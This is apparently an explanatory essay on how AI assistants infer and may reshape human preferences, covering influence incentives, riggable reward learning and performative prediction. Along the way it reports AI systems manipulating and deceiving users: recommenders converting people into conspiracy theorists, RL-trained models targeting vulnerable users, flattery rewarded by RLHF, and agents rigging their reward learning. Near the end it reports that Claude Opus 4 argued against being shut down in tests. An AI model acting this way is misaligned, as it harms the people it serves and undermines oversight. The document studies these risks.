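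Results also varied a lot between participants. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. When participants had to pick the one that would work better for them, 56% of those for whom one was better picked it, which is not reliably different from guessing. When the instructions and the earlier choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time.

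The test measures success by what people chose next, which is reasonable for small lotteries but favours evidence from choices. Suppose Ana tells the assistant that she wants to stop answering work emails at midnight, and then answers one. By this standard her statement was wrong, though it may be the better guide to what she wants. Ellis and Huang point out that true preferences may be unclear when short-term temptation or a wish to look good makes people say one thing and do another. The lotteries were also very similar to one another, whereas Ana has not made 13 earlier decisions about leaving work to care for a parent that the assistant could learn from.

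The success of the AI-written instructions suggests a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. The assistant could draft a description of Ana's preferences from her past choices and ask her to correct it. She could then tell it that she turned down the second promotion because she disliked the new director, which her choices alone wouldn't have revealed. Ellis and Huang didn't test whether people correct such drafts well, and reading one might change what Ana wants as well as help her describe it.

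## What if the AI changes the preferences it is learning?

Most methods for inferring preferences assume that Ana's preferences stay the same while the assistant learns them. Psychologists have had reason to doubt this since the early 1970s, when they found that people give contradictory answers to questions that ought to be equivalent. An assistant that talks with Ana every day for a year can influence her preferences far more than the wording of a question can, and its training may reward it for doing so.

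### Answers that depend on the question

In a problem from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. One will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one in three chance of saving everybody and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% of people chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described by how many would die, so that the first meant 400 deaths, most people chose the gamble. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Framing* explains that people compare outcomes with a reference point. Saving 200 people is a gain compared with 600 deaths, and people tend to play safe with gains. Losing 400 is a loss compared with no deaths, and people tend to gamble to avoid losses.

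The kind of answer people are asked to give can also affect the preferences they express, even if the options look the same. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, tested this with real money in a Las Vegas casino. Over ten weeks, 44 people finished at least one round of the game, including seven who worked as dealers. They saw bets in pairs. In one pair, the safer bet had a 10 in 12 chance of winning 9 chips and otherwise lost 3, while the riskier bet had a 3 in 12 chance of winning 91 and otherwise lost 21. Both are worth 7 chips on average.

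Players first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it back to the dealer, under rules that made an honest price the best strategy. Someone who prefers a bet should also ask more for it. With the favourable bets, players chose the safer one 229 times out of 484. In 185 of those cases (81%), the same player later priced the riskier one higher. When players had chosen the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 10% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain the pattern.

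Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win, here 91 chips, and don't lower it enough to allow for the long odds. People who only have to choose have no such starting point. The game also included unfavourable bets, which were mirror images of the favourable ones. The results for these bets count against another explanation, that players asked high prices for risky bets because they wanted to keep and play them. In 76% of the cases where players had chosen the bet with the larger possible loss, they later offered to pay more to get rid of it than to get rid of the other.

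Experience with the options helps a little. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people watch the lotteries being played before they decided. The usual reversal became less common but remained more common than the opposite one.

In 1972 Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that such responses could do an injustice to a person's "underlying system of values", which assumes that the person has one. On a later view, people construct many preferences when asked, so in those cases there may be no underlying values for the answers to distort. The casino results fit both accounts. They show that a question can affect an answer, but not that it changes the person.

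Separate evidence suggests that answering can have a lasting effect. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people who chose between two things came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, as Ana's are. If the assistant asks her to compare keeping her job with leaving it and she picks the job, that choice may make the job look better to her next week. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting people's preferences influences how those preferences form.

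### A model of preferences that change

The standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and a single fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change as well. They write θ for a person's *cognitive state*, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. The rule for what happens next becomes

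T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that an action a, taken in situation s when the person is in state θ, leads to situation s′ and leaves her in state θ′. Carroll and colleagues call the result a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. Each state of the person has its own reward function, which can also score moments when she is in a different state. For example, Ana has views today about a future in which she has given up work, and she will also have views about it when she is living it.

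A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In the main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal when the system does nothing.

| What the system does | Score from Bob as he is now | Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
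|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

The case is ambiguous because Bob's present standards imply that the system should never show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but his altered standards imply that it should always show him the content, even before he becomes one.

Suppose Bob scores each action according to his state at the time, as happens when a recommender system counts clicks. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing him conspiracy content both times scores −100 + 100 = 0, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and showing him the content every time scores 100. Over ten steps, the totals are 100 and 800. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start and nobody designed it to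 spread conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues argue that concluding from these scores that Bob is better off assumes that satisfaction at different times can be added up, and that 100 points means the same to both versions of Bob. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Perhaps the present Bob should object more strongly the longer he would remain a conspiracy theorist, which would stop the total from favouring exposure. But then the altered Bob could raise his own scores in response, and so on without end. Adding up the scores therefore can't settle whether it would be wrong to convert Bob.

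An alternative is to score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. That protects him as long as he isn't already a conspiracy theorist. If he is, the system will keep him that way, and if he loses interest, it will show him more conspiracy theories to bring him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Updating the system with Bob's latest preferences might not help, because by then he may want more conspiracy theories.

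Serving the initial self can also go wrong without lock-in. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it. An assistant that serves the initial Derek pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he scores every further step at −10. It also changes his preferences as a side effect of giving him what he first wanted, even though the point of using his initial preferences was to remove any reason for changing them.

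If the objective scored each moment by Derek's preferences at the time, the assistant would leave him alone. That objective is fine for Derek but harms Bob, and the one that protects Bob makes Derek miserable.

### Whose evaluation should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Several refer to the natural course, their term for how the person would change if the AI did nothing. They say an objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it makes the person's preferences depart from that course, even if only as a side effect.

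| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Making the person easier to satisfy later | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | The person at the end, looking back | Ending with a person who approves | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Carrying out the first wishes | Locks preferences in, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
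| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been at each moment without the AI | Following preferences that change by themselves | Cannot aim for anything better than the natural course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no departure from the natural course allowed | Pleasing the person without changing them | Often leaves nothing for the AI to do |
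| Myopic | The person now, for one step only | Immediate approval | Serves clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | One chosen version of the person, perhaps an idealised one | Whatever that version wants | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it can still change the person |
| Unanimity (ParetoUD) | Every version the person could become | Improvements that no version objects to | May permit only inaction |

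Some of these objectives resemble what developers already do. The usual way of training language models on human comparisons is close to the final objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have affected them. Training can then favour anything that leaves a rater approving, such as flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward information. The resemblance is loose because reading one answer is unlikely to change a rater as much as conspiracy theories change Bob. But the flattering version of GPT-4o is at least consistent with training having this effect.

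The unanimity standard is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy π passes only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable state θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to the person in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This allows some influence. For example, if every version of Ana would be glad to know about the three-day week, the assistant may tell her about it, even though the news could change what she wants.

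But Bob's present self scores each exposure 110 points lower than doing nothing, so he vetoes any plan that includes one. Bob as a conspiracy theorist would hate to be left alone, but he can't veto inaction, because it is the baseline for judging every other policy. Doing nothing is therefore the only policy that passes, and this will often happen when versions of a person disagree strongly. The problem seems likely to get worse as AI systems become more persuasive, because a system that could turn Ana into more kinds of person would need the approval of all of them.

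Leaving Bob alone may well be right, but Carroll and colleagues describe another case in which inaction is harder to defend. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to. If it does so anyway, she will feel energised and will then want to be nudged, even when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. An AI that relies only on the scores must therefore either nudge Diana and convert Bob or leave both alone, even though many people would want to help Diana and protect Bob.

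This seems to be the strongest argument that no formula of this kind can be right in general. One could reply that the model leaves out relevant differences between the cases, such as that exercise is good for Diana and the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that developers could include everything relevant for a system that deals with all kinds of situations. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

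The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every reward function and how its actions change them, so better information about Bob would not remove the disagreement between his two selves. A more awkward limitation is that the model can't directly represent meta-preferences, such as an objection to a machine changing his mind, although it does let Bob give a low score to seeing conspiracy theories.

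### Planning further ahead, or less far

Since Bob is safe from a system that plans only two steps ahead, developers might try to prevent influence by keeping the planning horizon short. This helps because a system can't learn to carry out a plan that takes longer than its horizon. Also, if influencing someone reduces reward at first, a short horizon may not leave enough time for later gains to make up for the loss.

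The initial loss only delays the problem, though. In Bob's case, the first exposure scores 110 points less than doing nothing, and each later one scores 90 more. Even if the first exposure scored a million points less, the system would have a higher total after 11,112 later ones. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change once and never change back. If the average score per step after the change is higher than anything possible without it, a system that maximises real-time scores will have an influence incentive once its horizon is long enough.

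A short horizon has a different weakness. Clickbait gets a high score when someone clicks on it, but it leaves them disillusioned with the system's recommendations, which lowers their later scores. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait every time. One that plans further ahead counts the later losses and shows ordinary news instead, which was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. So a longer horizon discourages influence that people will come to dislike, but encourages influence that makes them easier to please, such as turning them into contented conspiracy theorists who will never give the low scores that would deter the system.

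The right horizon therefore depends on the kinds of influence a system could have. An assistant like Ana's could have many, and no single setting would prevent them all.

### Steering the answer

Bob's system gets better scores by changing him. A system can also do so by controlling what it learns about a person. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an AI that learns its reward function while already trying to earn reward, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They compare it to a child choosing between becoming a banker and a doctor. The child will ask one parent and accept the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier.

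If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning *riggable*. Learning is *unriggable* if the reward function the AI expects to end up with, averaged over the possible answers, is the same whatever the AI does.

A stronger condition is that learning be *uninfluenceable*, which means that facts about the world settle the reward function and the AI's actions only help it find out what they are. If μ stands for a possible world and h for everything the AI has done and seen, the probability it gives to a reward function R must have the form

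P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum is over possible worlds. The AI's actions can affect how well it knows which world it is in, but not which reward function goes with each world. The child satisfies this condition if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", whatever the other would say. The child can't expect a better answer from one than from the other, so the learning is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the answer still depends on which one the child asks. A chess example shows why this matters. A coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black, and the AI is rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, the AI can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half with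 or without the swap, so the learning is again unriggable. The AI can still expect more reward if it makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career example on a small grid, with a penalty of 0.1 for each move. They treated the mother's answer as correct and found that agents trained on the flawed learning processes behaved oddly.

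- When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother to hear what it already knew, then walked back for the money. It scored 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9.
- When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. As long as it had not asked, it counted each career as equally likely to be correct, so it took the money and gave itself a score of 4.9. The true score was −0.1.
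- When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected to score 5.2, but its true average was 2.45, because the father was often wrong.

Riggable learning can also make an AI accept a loss that is bad under every set of preferences it might learn. If asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

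The Las Vegas results suggest how an AI could do this with people. When players chose between favourable bets, they picked the riskier one 53% of the time, but when they priced the bets, they put a higher price on the riskier one 86% of the time. Suppose an AI earns 10 points for concluding that a player prefers the riskier bet and 1 point for concluding that the player prefers the safer one. It can expect about 5.8 points if it asks players to choose and about 8.7 if it asks for prices, so it would do better to ask for prices. It could do this without lying to anyone or pressuring them. Similarly, an assistant that found it easier to help people who keep their jobs could learn which questions lead people like Ana to say that they want to stay.

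Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to make the reward function depend on something the AI cannot affect. An AI told to pursue whatever goal somebody put in an envelope an hour ago can't change that goal, but an AI told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour can write the goal itself. People could instead tell the AI to pursue the goal the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the AI on. The AI can still put a goal in the envelope, but doing so reveals nothing about what the goal would otherwise have been.

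For Ana, this would mean serving the preferences she would have reached without the assistant. That removes the incentive to steer her answers, but the assistant would also ignore anything she works out with its help, and she wanted it for that help. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers would have to define the process rigorously in advance. That is hard to reconcile with letting people correct an assistant as they go.

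Uninfluenceable learning also stops the AI from altering its goal, but it may not protect the person. If Derek's assistant took its goal from an envelope he sealed before he met it, nothing it did could change that goal, but it would still make him an unhappy poet.

### Experiments on influence

These models show that some objectives reward influencing people, but we need evidence from real systems to know whether they can change people and whether training leads them to do it. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing which posts appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 American elections, people who stopped using Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Both studies show that a platform can affect how people feel, but neither shows that its software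 learned to cause such changes to score better.

In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative or deceptive responses. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Additional safety training, or having another model filter the training responses, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

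The experiment used artificial users and models that are now old, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in current products. But it shows that the incentive in Bob's example can affect what a language model learns. It also suggests that tests based on average behaviour could easily miss the problem, since a review of 100 conversations would include only about two with vulnerable users.

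We now have much better evidence that AI systems can persuade real people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation shows that a conversation affected what someone did, but not whether it changed their preferences or for how long. Persuasion experiments also don't measure how often an assistant would influence people without being asked. But we can no longer safely assume that an AI with an incentive to influence people would be too unpersuasive to do so.

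### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran think that preventing AI from influencing preferences is an implausible goal, and that developers should try to govern the influence instead, an approach they call *constructive alignment*. They describe preferences as having layers, starting with momentary wants, then practical goals, then a person's sense of who she is, and finally her most general values. Ana's wish for a quiet evening belongs to the first layer, and her commitment to her family belongs to the last two.

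Their model tracks the state of the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs. It also separates what the AI does from how the product presents information and frames options and questions. This is useful because the two may need different remedies. If people give different answers because the questions call for prices instead of choices, the remedy may be to redesign the questions instead of retraining the AI.

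The AI then tries to improve its best estimate of the person's well-being over time, within five constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, but developers would set them, and they might not match Ana's own wishes about how others may change her.

| Constraint | What it asks of the AI | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between layers of preference within a limit | Help her find working hours that fit with caring for her father |
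| Reflective endorsement | Bring about a course of events that she does not reject when she looks back | She should still approve of how things went a year later |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences within a set distance of a baseline | It may not turn a devoted manager into someone who despises office work |
| Epistemic integrity | Do not make her factual beliefs less accurate | It must not exaggerate how often carers recover their careers |
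| Empowerment under uncertainty | Protect her options when it is unclear what she wants | Suggest unpaid leave before resignation |

This is more flexible than the unanimity standard, since the AI can do something that one possible version of Ana would dislike. But the constraints also have weaknesses. An assistant could reduce Ana's inner conflict by making her care less about her father. Reflective endorsement is judged by a person's final preferences, so it has the same flaw as the final objective, and Bob would satisfy it if he became a contented conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran mention that developers could require endorsement over a longer period, but Bob might stay contented throughout.

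Preventing such cases is largely the job of bounded influence. At each time t, it measures

Δ(t) = d(average θ_t with the AI, average θ_t under the baseline)

where d is some measure of distance between preferences. There is one limit on Δ at every step and another on its total over time. The first is supposed to prevent rapid change, but as written it restricts how far Ana is from the baseline, not how fast she got there. Suppose that her commitment to her career is a number between 0 and 1, that it would stay at 0.6 without the assistant, and that the limit is 0.1. The assistant could move her to 0.7 overnight, but could not help her get to 0.8 over ten years.

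The limit on the total also counts a lasting change again at every step. A shift of 0.1 that lasts 50 weeks uses up 5 points of the allowance, while one that wears off after a week uses only 0.1. Good advice that stays with Ana could therefore use up more of the allowance than a passing manipulation. Both limits also rely on averages. An assistant that was equally likely to raise her commitment by 0.3 or lower it by 0.3 would leave the average unchanged, so it would pass both limits despite being certain to change her a great deal.

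Better formulas could probably fix these problems, and Kanwal and Tran present theirs as a starting point. They leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure distance and where to set the limits. Epistemic integrity seems the easiest constraint to defend, because it doesn't depend on a view about which life is best for Ana. But someone still has to decide what is factually wrong, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is limited.

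The choice of baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some contexts and a human tutor in education, where students are supposed to change. But if someone has gambled every night for years, minimal intervention probably means more gambling, and a strict limit on influence would protect the habit. They accept that in cases such as addiction, intervention may be necessary to preserve a person's agency. Someone would then have to decide which changes count as improvements, and the formula includes no rule for choosing who.

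## Can asking people what they want run in a circle?

If someone has to decide which changes in Ana's preferences count as improvements, Ana is the obvious choice. But her answer may depend on how the assistant asks, what it predicts she will do, or what she thinks it recommends. Asking her then creates a dependency loop, in which the assistant relies on an answer that depends partly on the assistant itself.

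Some loops are harmless. Suppose Ana rates how much she wants to keep her job, the assistant tells her its estimate of that rating, and she then revises the rating. The estimate is consistent if it matches her revised rating. If hearing an estimate x leads her to a rating of f(x), then x is consistent when f(x) = x. Mathematicians call such values *fixed points*.

| Ana's rating after she hears x | Consistent estimates | If the assistant starts at 0 and keeps updating |
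|---|---|---|
| 3 + x/2 | Only 6 | 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6 |
| 3 + x | None | 3, 6, 9 and so on without end |
| x | Every number | 0 for ever |

In the top row, Ana adds 3 points of her own to half of what she hears, and the assistant's estimate ends up at 6 wherever it starts. In the bottom row, she adds nothing of her own, so every estimate turns out to be right and the assistant keeps its first one.

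### Choosing how to be asked

Ana could make up her mind alone with a list of pros and cons, or over a weekend of talking to her father and brother. If these lead to different answers, the assistant needs to know which method she would rather rely on. Her preference between the methods is a meta-preference, and her answer may again depend on how the assistant asks. She might favour the list if the assistant asks her at work, and the family weekend if it asks her in her father's kitchen.

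It would help if some procedure were right regardless of what Ana thought of it. Giving her accurate information is the best candidate, since she would at least learn about the three-day week. But information doesn't settle how she should weigh her father against her work, or whether she should decide calmly or while she feels the full force of his distress. Anyone who insists on calm is making a value judgement. And if her true preferences are whatever the right procedure produces, the procedure is like Enoch's watch that determined the time, and nothing can show that it is wrong.

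The assistant could instead use whichever procedure Ana prefers now. But she may be as torn about the procedure as about the job, and the assistant would then need another procedure to settle which one she prefers. Even if her preference is clear, treating it as final means she can never be wrong about it. Suppose she trusts her list, and it favours moving her father to a care home 200 miles away. She might reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the list.

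Stuart Armstrong, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, proposes that an AI start from a person's revealed preferences and correct them for biases. Something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. Higher-order preferences overrule the ones below them. For example, a diner orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then hears that there is also cherry and switches to blueberry. Most people have a meta-preference against letting an option they don't take affect their choice in this way. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to look greedy, is also letting an option they don't take affect their choice. People who think the guest is being sensible have a still higher preference that overrules the meta-preference in this case. Armstrong stops after a fixed number of levels because the process might not settle if it went on indefinitely.

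Perhaps the higher preference shouldn't always take priority. Suppose Ana loves her job but wishes she didn't, because she grew up hearing that ambition was unbecoming in a daughter. Armstrong's rule would treat her ambition as a bias, but her wish to be rid of it is also a preference, and arguably has the worse origin. He considers weighing the levels against each other but says it is unclear how. He also warns that an AI's choice of questions can influence which meta-preferences people endorse.

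Perhaps a better-informed Ana should choose the procedure, but then someone has to decide how to inform her. A weaker requirement is that Ana should still think a procedure was a good way to decide after she has used it.

| How Ana decides | What she concludes | How she then thinks people should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Alone with a list | Her independence matters most, so she will keep her job | Alone, without pressure from family |
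| Over a weekend with her father and brother | Her family matters most, so she will leave | Together, because the decision affects them all |
| With an online quiz at two in the morning | She will leave | In any way but this one |

This test rules out the quiz, but the other two procedures both pass because each leads Ana to values that favour it. A skilled manipulator could also pass, as the system that converted Bob would. In other cases, no procedure passes. If deciding alone left Ana feeling selfish and wishing she had talked to her family, while the weekend left her feeling pressured and wishing she had decided alone, she would reject whichever procedure she had used.

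More checking may not help. Ana could ask a friend to check her reasoning and another friend to check the first, or she could take a month instead of a week. In practice she will stop when further checking isn't worth the trouble. That reason for stopping doesn't work for a theory that defines her true preferences as the result of an ideal procedure, because someone can always describe a more thorough one. The best reply is that further checking may eventually stop changing the answer. Different procedures may also agree in ruling out many options, such as leaving her father to fend for himself.

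A different problem arises when Ana already has all the relevant information. Suppose the right choice is whatever she would choose with that information. If she asks what to do, the answer is to do whatever she would choose now, which tells her nothing. She has to choose, and her choice determines the right answer instead of matching one that already existed. An assistant might try to help by predicting her choice, but hearing the prediction first could affect what she chooses.

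### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, D(θ) for the data that people generate once the model is in use, and ℓ for a measure of its error. A model with settings θ* is *performatively stable* if

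θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ*)

This means that after people have reacted to the model, no other model would predict the resulting data better. Developers usually deal with changing data by *retraining*, which means collecting new data, fitting a new model, putting it into use and repeating. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

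ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount, γ is the least curvature of the error measure and β limits how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If the model predicts a single number and the error measure is the squared difference, γ equals β. The condition is then that raising the forecast by one point moves the outcome by less than one point. The top row of the earlier table meets this condition, since each extra point in the assistant's estimate moves Ana's rating by half a point.

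Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes what determines the result. In the simplest version, the outcome is a fixed part s, which doesn't depend on the forecast, plus the forecast multiplied by a weight b. The only stable forecast is

s / (1 − b)

unless b is 1, in which case there is none as long as s is not zero. With s = 3 and b = 0.5, this gives 6. Retraining only approaches that value by itself if b is between −1 and 1, but Hardt proves that adding a penalty for large forecasts can make it settle even if b is much larger. The forecast it settles on is then too small. With s = 3, b = 1 and a penalty that halves each new forecast, the forecast settles at 3 while the outcome is 6.

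Developers can also measure how much of an outcome their forecasts produced. If successive forecasts without a penalty are 0, 3 and 4.5, the second change is half the first, so b is 0.5 and developers can calculate the other values from it. This works in Hardt's basic model because the fixed part and the weight stay constant from round to round. Developers could apply it to forecasts for thousands of carers, but not to a decision that Ana makes only once.

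Knowing the fixed part may not settle what she should do. Suppose a forecast affects people's satisfaction a little if they stay in work but a lot if they leave. Staying gives 4 points plus 0.2 times the forecast, and leaving gives 3 points plus 0.5 times the forecast. The stable forecasts are 5 for staying and 6 for leaving. Leaving scores higher only because people respond more to being told that it will go well. The extra satisfaction is real, but it would be odd to say that the assistant had discovered it as a fact about what people wanted.

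#### Being right about everything

Now suppose Ana adapts completely. If the assistant predicts that she will stay and be content, she stays, hires a carer and is content. If it predicts that she will leave and be content, she does that instead. Either prediction would come true, so her choice depends on which one the assistant happens to make first.

The two outcomes don't have to be equally good. Suppose the assistant could predict either that Ana will stay and be at 8 out of 10 or that she will leave and be at 5, and whichever prediction it makes comes true. Both predictions are stable and have no error, so a developer who looks only at error has no reason to prefer the first, even though Ana ends up three points lower under the second.

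Perdomo and colleagues also define a *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest error on the data it brings about. A version of their coin-tossing example shows how this differs from a stable model. Suppose that, without any forecast, 70% of one group would stay in their jobs and 30% of an equally large second group would, and that a forecast moves each figure by a fifth of the gap between the forecast and 50%. The stable forecast for the first group is 75%, and 75% of them then stay. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although only about 77% then stay. The optimal forecast is further from the group's actual rate, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because it makes people's choices more uniform and therefore easier to predict. "Optimal" here describes the forecaster's error, and minimising that error creates an influence incentive.

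According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers often look for a stable model as a proxy for an optimal one because stable models are easier to find. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close if forecasts influence people only weakly and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. For Ana, however, both are proxies for whether the forecast helped her.

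A forecast can help by prompting people to act in ways that stop it coming true. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. In Wisconsin, researchers found that the likelihood of graduating jumps for students below the cut-off. Similarly, if Ana's assistant warns her that she will be exhausted by March and she then arranges a carer for the nights, the warning has helped her by prompting the change that made it false.

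#### When no prediction can be right

Ana might also be contrary. Suppose she stays if the assistant puts her chance of leaving at 50% or more, and leaves otherwise. Each retraining then reverses the assistant's prediction. Perdomo and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that a stable model may not exist.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the forecaster switch at random among several models. They prove that one can always find a stable mixture of models, without assuming anything about how people react. In Ana's case, the mixture could be forecasts of 50% and 49.9%, used equally often. She would stay after the first and leave after the second, and no single alternative forecast would do noticeably better on the results. This is a mathematical achievement, since finding a single stable model can be impossible or computationally intractable. But the mixture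 would be useless to Ana, because she would learn almost nothing from the forecasts, and a random difference of 0.1 percentage points would determine whether she leaves her job.

### When each waits for the other

Ana and her father each want the other to be happy, so how well things go for one depends on how well they go for the other. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when utilities that depend on one another like this still give each person a definite ranking of the options.

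Suppose Ana keeps her job. Leaving her father's happiness aside, this is worth 10 to her, and leaving hers aside, it is worth 4 to him. Each also counts half of the other's total:

u₁ = 10 + 0.5u₂

u₂ = 4 + 0.5u₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = 12 + 0.25u₁, so Ana's total is 16 and her father's is 12. No other pair satisfies both.

Suppose Ana's own score for leaving her job is 6 and her father's is 10. The same method gives about 14.7 for her and 17.3 for him. She still prefers to stay and he still prefers that she leave, even though each cares about the other. Ana's ranking can also be found without the loop. Adding half her father's own score to hers gives 12 for staying and 11 for leaving, so the order is the same.

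With larger weights, the equations can have no solution or one that makes no sense. If Ana and her father each count the whole of the other's total, then u₁ = 10 + u₂ and u₂ = 4 + u₁, so u₁ = 14 + u₁, which is impossible. If each counts double the other's total, the solution is −6 for Ana and −8 for her father. Raising Ana's own enjoyment by 3 would then lower her total by 1, which makes no sense for two people who wish each other well. For two people with positive weights, the equations give sensible totals when the product of the weights is less than 1.

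If each person wants only for the other to be happy, the equations are u₁ = u₂ and u₂ = u₁, and any two equal numbers satisfy them. Similarly, if Ana wants whatever her father wants and he wants whatever she wants, staying and leaving are both consistent with their preferences. Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* presents a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti as well as each other. The spaghetti matters because it gives each of them something to want that doesn't depend on the other.

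An assistant could look for the equivalent of spaghetti by asking Ana and her father separately how they would feel about each option if the other had no view. It would then have her 10 and 6 and his 4 and 10 before the loop started. But if both honestly replied that they had no view of their own, further questions would not uncover one.

The same thing can happen between Ana and the assistant. She asks what it thinks she wants, and it tries to defer to her. Suppose her own leaning towards leaving is 30 out of 100, but she gives this only a fifth of the weight and gives the assistant's latest estimate the rest. The assistant first guesses 70, then repeats whatever she last said. The only consistent answer is 30, her own leaning, even though she gives it so little weight.

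They might take a long time to reach the consistent answer. She says 62 after one exchange, about 56 after two, and is still at 34 after ten. If she stops after the first, as a tired person might, she leaves with an answer that is mostly the assistant's guess. If she gives her own leaning no weight, they stay at 70, and each thinks the answer came from the other. The calculation also assumes that her private leaning stays at 30. Hearing "70" several times might well change it, and then the consistent answer would change too.

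### Asking a model what it wants

Ana's life with her father and her career began before she had an assistant, so her answers draw partly on experience the assistant didn't shape. When a developer asks an AI model what it wants, much less of the answer is independent of the developer, because the developer trained the model.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about the development and use of future models. It did not commit to acting on those preferences. One reason for the interviews was that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic called the most speculative of its concerns. Another was safety, because in tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down and replaced, and sometimes behaved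 in worrying ways when it had no other option.

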